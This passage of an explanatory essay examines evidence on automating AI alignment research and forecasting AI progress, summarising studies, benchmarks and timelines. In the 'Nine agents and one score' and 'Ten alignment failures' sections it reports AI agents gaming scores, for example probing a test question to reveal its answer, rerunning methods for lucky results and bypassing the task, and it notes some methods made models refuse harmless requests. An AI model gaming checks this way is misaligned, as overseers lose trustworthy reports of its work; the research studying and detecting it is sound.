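It is harder to judge how new the ideas were. Aaronson reported that experts had worked through the proof of his conjecture and understood it. When OpenAI refuted a long-standing assumption about how hard a logic problem called 3-SAT is, researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow. Such quick understanding suggests that the proofs relied largely on tools experts already had, though many proofs are much easier to follow than to find. Even a new combination of known tools would be an achievement, because most of Gick and Holyoak's students failed to see that a known idea applied.

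Mathematics also gives models the most favourable conditions. They have been trained on most of its literature, and a proof-checking program can test each attempt exactly. The theorems show that reasoning can go far beyond stored conclusions when knowledge is plentiful and checking is reliable, but not that it can make up for missing knowledge.

The research group Epoch AI tested more ordinary work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). It gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task, though two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent of the staff standard and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Success on tests with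 clear answers therefore did not predict which of the two would do better at this work.

Epoch found that, on research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble telling which findings mattered. An organisation's standards are partly house style, and an able newcomer might also miss them at first. Epoch also found that the models preferred their own work to better work by people. Unfamiliarity explains this less well, because the models could see both versions.

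## 2022 to 2026: alignment research as a test case

In 2022 the alignment researcher Jan Leike proposed that his field first build an AI system that does alignment research as well as the best people, then let it do much of the remaining research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith lists scarce data among the reasons this plan could fail. Alignment is a young field, so there are few examples of good work to train on and few experts who can give feedback. His only answer is that developers would have to find a way around the shortage, and he says it might be a more fundamental barrier.

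### Which parts are short of data

Carlsmith gives more space to telling good research from bad, and he sorts research by how people evaluate it. People judge some work by whether a number improves, such as how often jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's rules) succeed. In empirical science, they ask whether an experiment was sound and what its results mean, and further experiments settle many disagreements. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, people can only think and argue.

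Alignment research includes all of these. Carlsmith's empirical examples include work by Jan Betley and colleagues, who trained models to write insecure code and found that they became misaligned more broadly. His conceptual examples include Nick Bostrom's early case for worrying about alignment and attempts to define what an agent is. Work can also move between the groups. Researchers argued about deceptive AI for years before they had models to test their ideas on.

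The kind of scarcity differs from one part of the field to another.

| Part of alignment research | Examples to learn from | Feedback | Agreed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving a measured score | Experiments can produce thousands | Minutes to hours | Yes, if the score measures the right thing |
| Empirical studies of how models behave | Some, and experiments can add more | Usually available, but slower | Mostly on the results, less on what they imply |
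| Conceptual work, such as arguing that a method will fail on smarter systems | Few | Late or never | Often none |

Carlsmith therefore hopes to automate empirical work first, since experiments on models run at computer speed. He hopes to then use that work to improve how people check conceptual research. For example, developers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other specialities can reach those results with the model's help. Conceptual research may be harder to check but no harder for AI to do. In 2025 he already found the leading models better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates.

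### When human judgement is the weak point

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, are less hopeful in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They separate crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy tasks, which do not. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. For example, anyone can see whether a picture shows a bus, though nobody can specify the exact criteria. Others are hard to supervise, meaning that people's judgement of the answers is systematically wrong, not just uncertain.

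Their historical example is the ether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. Experiments eventually forced physicists to give it up. Alignment researchers cannot rely on the same kind of correction, because nobody can safely give a dangerous system the chance to do serious harm and watch what it does. They have to run honesty tests or study weaker models, then judge how far the results apply to the system they care about. If that judgement is too optimistic, a company may release the system before anyone finds the mistake.

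Combining many results is also hard. Suppose ten studies look for signs that a new model is secretly working against its developers, and each has a 50 per cent chance of missing them. If the studies err independently, the chance that all ten miss the signs is 1 in 1,024. But suppose they all rely on the same assumption about how models work, and all miss the signs if it is false. If the assumption has a 10 per cent chance of being false, the chance that all ten miss the signs is about 10 per cent, a hundred times as high. Reviewers could find no mistake in any single study and still be far too confident in the combined result.

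Bowkis and colleagues expect automation to make errors harder to catch. Training a model on reviewers' approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues also think empirical work requires more judgement than Carlsmith does. Even an automated search for bad behaviour involves deciding which behaviours to look for and how to read an ambiguous transcript.

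This is an argument about what is likely to go wrong, with no estimate of how often alignment researchers misjudge such questions. It also applies to people as well as machines, because these tasks give experts little of the prompt, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought reliable intuition needs. If the experts are systematically wrong, a machine that matches them is wrong too.

### Nine agents and one score

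Three experiments from 2026 tested how well AI models do different parts of alignment research. All three came from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, and most of the models doing the research were Anthropic's.

In April Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave AI agents a problem that stands in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. A small model, the teacher, labels training examples and makes mistakes. A larger model, the student, learns from those labels. The aim is for the student to do as well as it would have done with correct labels. In the main task, the models had to predict which of two chat replies was better. The score is called performance gap recovered:

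(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

In a hypothetical example, the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the student would be right 80 per cent of the time if trained on correct labels. A method that recovers 0.23 of the gap brings the student to 64.6 per cent, and one that recovers 0.97 brings it to 79.4 per cent.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best result was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days. They proposed ideas, trained models, shared results on a forum and sent predictions to a server that returned a score. Their best method reached 0.97, at a total cost of about $18,000.

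The agents had several advantages. They worked for 800 hours in all, about seven times as long as two people working eight-hour days for a week. The people only tuned existing methods. The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked, so they could keep whichever method did well on the test examples by chance. But luck does not explain most of the gain. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method also recovered 0.94 of the gap on a mathematics task and 0.47 on a programming task, twice the human result on the programming task. The second-best method reached 0.75 in mathematics and made programming worse.

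The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right and ignored the teacher.
- In programming, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, which made both the teacher and the student unnecessary.
- Some trained the same method repeatedly from different random starting points and kept the luckiest result.
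- Some changed their answer to a single test question and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer.

The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten for the whole experiment. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries in which agents cheated, which it could do because people still understood what the agents had done.

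Wen and colleagues then tried one of the better methods, which had recovered 0.78 of the gap, on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could be due to chance. The method combines the teacher's labels with the larger model's own preferences, and on the company's data those preferences were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect they asked the model for its preferences too crudely. They tried only one method, so the failure is weak evidence about the others, but it shows that methods can score well on small models and fail on a larger one.

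Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague research direction, such as reweighting the training data. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and did much worse, though they still scored almost three times as high as the people had. The agents also succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. Anthropic suggests that many cheap experiments may make up for poor judgement about which ideas will work. This is plausible when a server can score every idea, much as the rules of chess determined the result of every game AlphaZero played. Anthropic acknowledges that it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation.

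### Ten alignment failures

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested agents on something closer to the ordinary work of making models behave, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten failures, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy, which means agreeing with users who are wrong. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to devise ways to retrain a small model. Each method got about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. Three to five public tests measured each failure, and the agents never saw the test questions.

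Each agent's method was scored by the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. Raising a model from 60 to 70 per cent, for example, closes a quarter of the gap. A method scored zero overall if it did not improve the result on even one of the tests for a failure.

On all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a further test that the agents did not know about. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly held when another AI tried to provoke the failure in conversations of one to five turns. But they often fell far short of a complete fix. On sycophancy, for example, the best method closed about 26 per cent of the gap. All ten retrained models also scored lower on following instructions, half of them by about 10 to 12 points. The check on general ability was too coarse to reject drops of that size.

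For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years of technical AI safety research experience proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea, and the team then ran it for them. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For three failures, no human method both improved the results on every test and passed the check on general ability.

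The people could not see a result and try again, while the agents' winner was the best of about 150 attempts. Even if scores differed only by chance, the best of 150 would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above the typical score, while the best of four would be about 1 above it. Chen and colleagues therefore treat this not as a direct comparison but as evidence that agents can search through far more methods than people can, at about $4 an hour against the $150 they paid each researcher.

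Another comparison is more informative about judgement. The team started 30 new runs from the human proposals and 30 without them, and the two sets did about equally well. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both centred on training the model to answer under pressure as it does without pressure. Both sides may have got that idea from published work. In a single trial on sycophancy, agents closed 21 per cent of the distance without the literature review that normally began a run, compared with 29 per cent with it. On this kind of problem, the experts' ideas seem to have added little to what an agent could find by reading and experimenting.

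People still decided what to measure, and the choice mattered a great deal. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in a document the model is reading. When the agents worked on only one prompt injection test, they closed 71 per cent of the gap on that test and 2 per cent on another, and made results on a third worse. Some methods succeeded on a single jailbreak test by making the model refuse harmless requests as well. An agent given a badly chosen score can therefore produce what looks like a large success.

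The monitors found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. Most of the cheats re-ran the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, and Chen and colleagues did not report any of the cheats as the method for a failure.

In a final trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 per cent in automated audits of all ten failures. The released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. This trial was much closer to real use than the work on small models, but it covered only failures that an automated audit can detect, and the agents cannot work on a failure that nobody has thought to measure.

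### Choosing between research proposals

No server can immediately score a decision about which project to start. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses experts' preferences to test that decision. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for empirical safety projects, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal got scores from four of them, who each then discussed disagreements with a partner and could change their scores.

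At first the researchers hardly agreed. The table shows how often their preferences matched those of colleagues who had not been in the same discussion.

| Preferences included | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Only those held with strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Only those held with strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
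| Final test, which also requires a gap of at least two points | 77% |

The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals, and a model scores a point each time it picks the proposal that the confident researcher preferred. Random guessing would score 50 per cent, and other researchers would score an estimated 77 per cent.

Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models, at 60 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 51 and GPT-5.6 Sol 48, no better than guessing. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, scored 56. The test did not include the models released that autumn.

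With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so Fable 5's true figure could be anywhere from 50 to 70, and the order of the models means little. The human figure also varies, from 70 to 82 per cent, depending on which pairs Baig and colleagues drop to stop a few proposals from dominating. Four proposals still appear ten times each. On the 52 pairs that don't include them, researchers score about 70 per cent and Fable 5 scores 62, a gap of 8 points compared with 17 on the full test.

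Part of the gap arises because the models rewarded proposals for answering their question well, although the instructions said not to. When both proposals answered the same question, Fable 5 picked the preferred one only 31 per cent of the time if it could see the question and 47 per cent if it could not, though these figures are also rough because there were only 18 such pairs. When the proposals answered different questions, it picked the preferred one 69 per cent of the time with the questions in view, compared with 76 per cent for the researchers.

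The labels are a larger problem, because they record which proposals researchers preferred, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which turned out well. One researcher supplied about 40 per cent of the labels, and all ten researchers came from two neighbouring organisations, where people are likely to share beliefs about what matters. If those beliefs are wrong as Bowkis and colleagues fear, a model with better judgement would lose points for it. Requiring confidence and a wide gap in scores also removed most of the close decisions. On the full range of proposals, the researchers' initial agreement was 53 per cent, which suggests either that the proposals were about equally good or that people could not tell which were better.

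A small trial outside the test supports the same conclusion. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues slipped two AI-written proposals into a real selection meeting, where they competed with proposals by professional researchers. One came last and the other 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that AI had written them.

Tests of conceptual work also depend on experts' opinions. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) contains 951 critiques of positions in AI safety, decision theory, ethics and other subjects, with expert ratings of how strong and correct each one is. It is one of three benchmarks that Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues built for questions without practical empirical feedback, as described in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026). These ratings are more useful than a bare preference because they can show that a critique makes a false claim, but they cannot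 show whether the experts are right about the position itself.

### General reasoning or knowledge of the field

If researchers do judge proposals better than models, they may reason better or know more about the field. Of 129 disagreements in the discussions recorded in TASTE, 23 per cent came from different expectations about what would happen, such as whether a technique would work in new settings. In another 9 per cent, one researcher did not know about earlier work, and in 17 per cent, someone had misread the proposal. Much of the judgement therefore seems to rest on beliefs about how models behave, which people acquire by working with them.

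The models have read far more published research than any of the ten people, so a lack of published facts is unlikely to explain the models' scores. They may lack knowledge that researchers rarely write down, such as which promising experiments failed. Wen and colleagues point out that papers mostly omit failures, while their agents recorded every one. If this is the knowledge the models lack, such records might help them more than another thousand papers would.

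Baig and colleagues found that letting Fable 5 reason for longer raised its score from 48 to 60 per cent, but no other model improved consistently. Showing models examples of the researchers' earlier judgements gave mixed results, with Kimi K3 rising from 59 to 66 per cent and Claude Opus 5 falling from 51 to 41. Judging by their explanations, the models seem to have often used the examples to guess which techniques a particular researcher liked. Neither result is strong evidence, because the test had only 92 pairs, and the second may reflect imitation of a person's preferences as much as learning about the field.

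Nobody gave the test to able people from outside alignment, so it cannot show where the researchers' lead comes from. A better experiment would compare experienced alignment researchers with equally able scientists from other fields. Half of the outsiders would judge the proposals immediately, and the other half after a month of reading about alignment. Models would take the same test with and without records of failed experiments. If the lead comes from general reasoning, both groups of outsiders should match the researchers. If it comes from published knowledge, only those who did the reading should. If neither group comes close, the lead probably depends on practice.

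The correct answers should come from results, not preferences. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research finished after a model's training data end, so that the outcome exists but the model cannot have read it. Participants could predict which of two studies found an effect, or which finding replicated. Agents like those of Chen and colleagues could also carry out both proposals in a pair. The test would have to be larger than TASTE. Each group would need to judge about 350 independent pairs for the test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 60 and 70 per cent accuracy.

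Such an experiment would cover only empirical alignment research, where results eventually arrive. There is no finished study to withhold for a claim about how a system smarter than any of today's will behave. For those claims, researchers could only test people and models on past predictions about AI whose outcomes are now known, and hope that skill at those carries over.

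## 2022 to 2026: forecasting AI in fields with little data

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that works with Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Eighty-nine superforecasters and 80 specialists in subjects such as AI, biology and nuclear war estimated the chance of catastrophes by 2100. They also answered questions that would resolve within about three years, including four on AI progress. The table shows the average probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

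| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress. On the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecast of 2.3 per cent for the Olympiad result scores 1.91 and one of 8.6 per cent scores 1.67, while 50 per cent would have scored 0.5. The specialists were less wrong, so general forecasting skill probably did not make up for not knowing the field. But all four outcomes followed from the same surge in training and computing power, so the four misses are closer to one piece of evidence than four. Across all the tournament's resolved questions, the two groups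 were about equally accurate. Both also expected green hydrogen to get cheaper much faster than it did, so they were not simply cautious about technology.

Forecasters who expected rapid progress have erred in the opposite direction. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027*, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026), and later raised the figure to about 75. At those rates, a year of predicted progress takes 16 to 18 months. That error is small compared with those in Simon and Newell's forecasts of 1958 and Lenat's for Cyc, which were decades too early.

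All of the tournament's resolved AI questions had answer keys. Nobody has a comparable record of forecasts about AI judgement, so forecasters have to extend trends from tasks they can measure.

### How long a task an AI can finish

Many forecasts start from the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines the 50 per cent horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes half the time. METR timed people with relevant expertise on tasks, mostly in software, and then fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures. In simplified form:

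chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^slope)

With a horizon of 40 hours and a slope of 1, a model would finish 50 per cent of 40-hour tasks, 80 per cent of 10-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 160-hour tasks.

The 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best models had a horizon of about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

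The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that no measure of AI ability has equal-sized units like degrees Celsius, so the shape of a curve may come from the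 measure rather than the ability.

Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of task. In 2025 METR's Thomas Kwa estimated that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software or mathematics. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), METR's November update, added tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new evaluations for METR's own research, and the staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They had improved at designing evaluations, however. METR had rated models "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, and it rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above" it.

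Even in ordinary technical work, horizons estimated from benchmarks are much longer than those found in actual use. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark estimates with data on tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google give their models. At 80 per cent success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, so the benchmark estimates would be about nine hours and six hours.

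Part of that gap comes from what people know. METR timed skilled people who were new to the particular project. An employee who has worked on the same code for two years would finish the same task sooner, so a model's horizon appears shorter when measured by that employee's time. Real tasks are also messier than METR's, and success is harder to define.

Using a time horizon measured on software tasks to predict when AI will be good at diplomacy assumes that reasoning is portable, so that skill gained on week-long programming tasks also appears in week-long negotiations. The measurement itself does not assume that reasoning and knowledge are separable in any sense.

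### One score for many benchmarks

Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into one index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale. The predicted score rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases relative to difficulty. On a benchmark whose curve has an average slope, a model one unit above the difficulty would score 73 per cent, and a model one unit below would score 27 per cent.

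This works only because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. In 2025 Epoch's Greg Burnham analysed the table of models and scores for underlying factors and found that one factor accounted for about half of the variation and closely matched the index. A second factor accounted for much less and distinguished models that were good at working as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics, most of them versions of Claude.

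Spearman found the same pattern in schoolboys' marks, and the same caution applies. Developers train models on mathematics, code and science together, and usually use more computing power for newer ones, so scores in all three would rise together even if practice in one subject never helped in another. The common factor makes general ability a useful summary of models, but it does not show that reasoning carries over from one subject to another. Training experiments could show this, but their results were mixed.

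The index also covers only tasks that someone can score, and two models about level on it performed quite differently on Epoch's own research tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that models trained to reason improved two to three times as fast as others on three measures. A fourth measure, based on WeirdML, a benchmark of deliberately unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. One benchmark is weak evidence, but Epoch also warns that progress on tasks that are hard to verify may not have sped up as much.

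Because the index combines reasoning and knowledge, a forecaster can use it without deciding whether the two are distinct. But applying it to a field that has no benchmark again assumes that reasoning carries over from other fields.

### A scorecard of human abilities

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and his colleagues took the opposite approach in *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025). They defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult. They took ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which extends Cattell's division of ability into fluid and crystallized, and weighted them equally. These include general knowledge, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory and long-term memory storage. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 a little under 60. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, which covers learning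 new things and keeping them.

This proposal treats reasoning and knowledge as distinct by scoring them separately. Evidence from brain damage and from models like QwQ supports that. But the ten abilities come from correlations among people, and a machine's strengths need not fall into the same groups. A total score can also hide a weakness that matters in a given field. A model with perfect marks on nine abilities and zero on long-term storage would score 90 per cent, yet it could not build up experience in a young field the way a new researcher does. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a very long prompt can also mask a model's lack of lasting memory.

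None of the ten abilities is research judgement. If a forecaster predicts that a model will choose good projects because its total score is high, they are assuming that reasoning is enough to choose them well.

### Research judgement as a number

The AI Futures Project's forecasting model first estimates when AI will automate coding, then when it will automate research judgement, which the group calls research taste.

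For coding, the group first used METR's horizons, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) treated their trend as the best single piece of evidence. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, saw "huge weaknesses" in this approach, because nobody knows what horizon would let a company do without its programmers. They now prefer to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and extrapolate how quickly uplift minus one doubles. For example, if programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, two doublings of the extra 0.5 would make them three times as fast.

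The model places an AI's judgement within the range found among human researchers and assumes that its position rises as AI improves. The best of a thousand researchers is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median. In an invented example, an AI that matched the median researcher in September 2026 and gained 0.3 standard deviations a month would match the best in July 2027. At half that rate, it would do so in mid-2028. The forecast therefore depends on the starting point and the rate, and nobody has measured either well.

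In November the group changed its forecast sharply. METR had estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold (2 to the power 0.8). Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 per cent.

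They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best researchers without AI. Their simple extrapolation of research judgement gives July or September 2027, and other simple methods give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median date was February 2027. In a typical run from this group, AI reached the judgement of a median researcher by September 2026.

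That last figure is inferred from the speed of progress, and the results of direct tests fit it poorly. No model matched the researchers on TASTE, though the test did not include that autumn's models. In June, METR (2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on in an open-ended research task. In November, METR (2026) called its successor, Mythos 5.2, a substantial step up on verifiable tasks but thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. The faster progress could instead have come from coding and from running many more experiments, while people still chose the experiments. Outsiders cannot easily check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

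The model assumes that judgement is distinct from coding skill and can lag behind it, but that the same general progress improves both. If judgement depends on practice where results are slow and unclear, better training on code may not improve it as fast as the model assumes.

### What OpenAI's agents finish

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported success rates for agents on its researchers' own tasks. The figures below come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) and count only tasks that agents finished without human help.

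| Research task | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | | 79% (August to October) |
| Writing code that runs models for users | | 25% (August to October) |

Agents' success rates differed more between kinds of task than they rose in seven months. The differences don't match the division between verifiable work and judgement. Agents usually failed at work on code for running models, even though engineers can test whether that code is correct and fast. The work may depend on knowing a large private system, which would mean there are few relevant examples despite the good feedback.

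OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate to agents. The figures understate progress if researchers delegate harder tasks as models improve, and overstate it if researchers have learned which tasks to keep for themselves. The rates also cover only tasks that someone chose to delegate, so they exclude questions that no researcher had yet thought to ask.

### A worked forecast

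Alignment research can illustrate how to combine such evidence. Suppose researchers spend 80 per cent of their time on work that AI makes ten times faster, and 20 per cent on work that it does not speed up. The same research would then take 0.8 ÷ 10 + 0.2, or 0.28, of the original time, so the whole field would move 1 ÷ 0.28, or about 3.6, times faster. A year of research would take a little over three months. If AI made the first kind of work a hundred times faster instead of ten, the overall speed-up would rise only to 4.8, and it could not exceed 5 however fast that work became.

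The tenfold figure is a guess, but a small experiment helps show how large a speed-up that is. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people spent eight hours making a training script run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Four successive speed-ups of that size would multiply to about ten. However, the task had an exact score, and the experiment compared two models, not AI with no AI.

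A better forecast splits the work by what is scarce and gives each part its own estimate. The shares of time here are invented.

| Part of the work | Share of time | Nearest evidence | Speed-up if judgement does not transfer | Speed-up if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments with a quick score | 50% | Agents beat people's methods on scored alignment problems | 10 | 10 |
| Studies whose results need interpreting | 30% | OpenAI's agents finished 46% of tasks of a few hours | 2 | 10 |
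| Choosing projects and conceptual arguments | 20% | METR's staff could use none of the evaluations that models designed | 1 | 10 |
| Whole field | 100% | | 2.5 | 10 |

The 2 in the middle row comes from assuming that agents do 46 per cent of the work and people do the other 54 per cent as before, which gives 1 ÷ 0.54, or about 1.9. Time spent checking the agents' work would lower this figure.

The estimated overall speedup is 2.5 times if judgement does not transfer from verifiable tasks and 10 times if it does. A middle case, in which interpreting studies becomes five times faster and choosing projects twice as fast, gives 4.8. The estimate also depends on how much of researchers' time judgement takes. If it took 40 per cent instead of 20, the first calculation would give 2.2 instead of 3.6.

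This arithmetic assumes that fast work cannot replace slow work. Sometimes it seems that it can, at least where a server scores every idea, judging by the automated researchers that tried many quick ideas instead of choosing well. But computing power may limit the gain, because ten times as many experiments may need ten times as many processors. In October, the median researcher at OpenAI already used $2,400 worth of AI a day at the company's list prices.

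A forecast for a field without agreed answers also needs to estimate how often the field's conclusions are right, as well as how fast research will go. If researchers are wrong about what a safe model looks like, finishing their studies ten times sooner means reaching the wrong conclusions sooner. For conceptual alignment research, there is no evidence on which to base an estimate of how often conclusions are right.

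### Three errors to watch for

Forecasters often measure AI against the best human. In the invented extrapolation above, AI matched the median researcher ten months before it matched the best of a thousand researchers. A company that cannot hire the best would benefit from AI at the earlier date. But in a field with poor feedback, neither date shows when AI can be trusted, because the best human may be unreliable too.

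Treating the measurable subtasks as the whole field raises the worked forecast from 3.6 to 10. This mistake is easy to make because there is data on the measurable subtasks and only anecdotes about the rest. Simon and Newell made a version of it when they extrapolated from logic puzzles and checkers to business strategy.

The remaining error is to assume that machines transfer skills as people do. Brain training failed to improve reasoning in people who practised for a few hours and had spent decades learning other things. Developers train a model on thousands of kinds of task and can change any of its parameters, so the same result need not hold. Small models trained on chat requests, for example, also got better at mathematics. Likewise, scientists carry their research skills from one speciality to the next, but that is no evidence that a model trained on code will carry its skills to other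 fields. Forecasters could test for transfer by measuring a model's judgement before and after training it on verifiable tasks alone, using decisions whose outcomes are already known.
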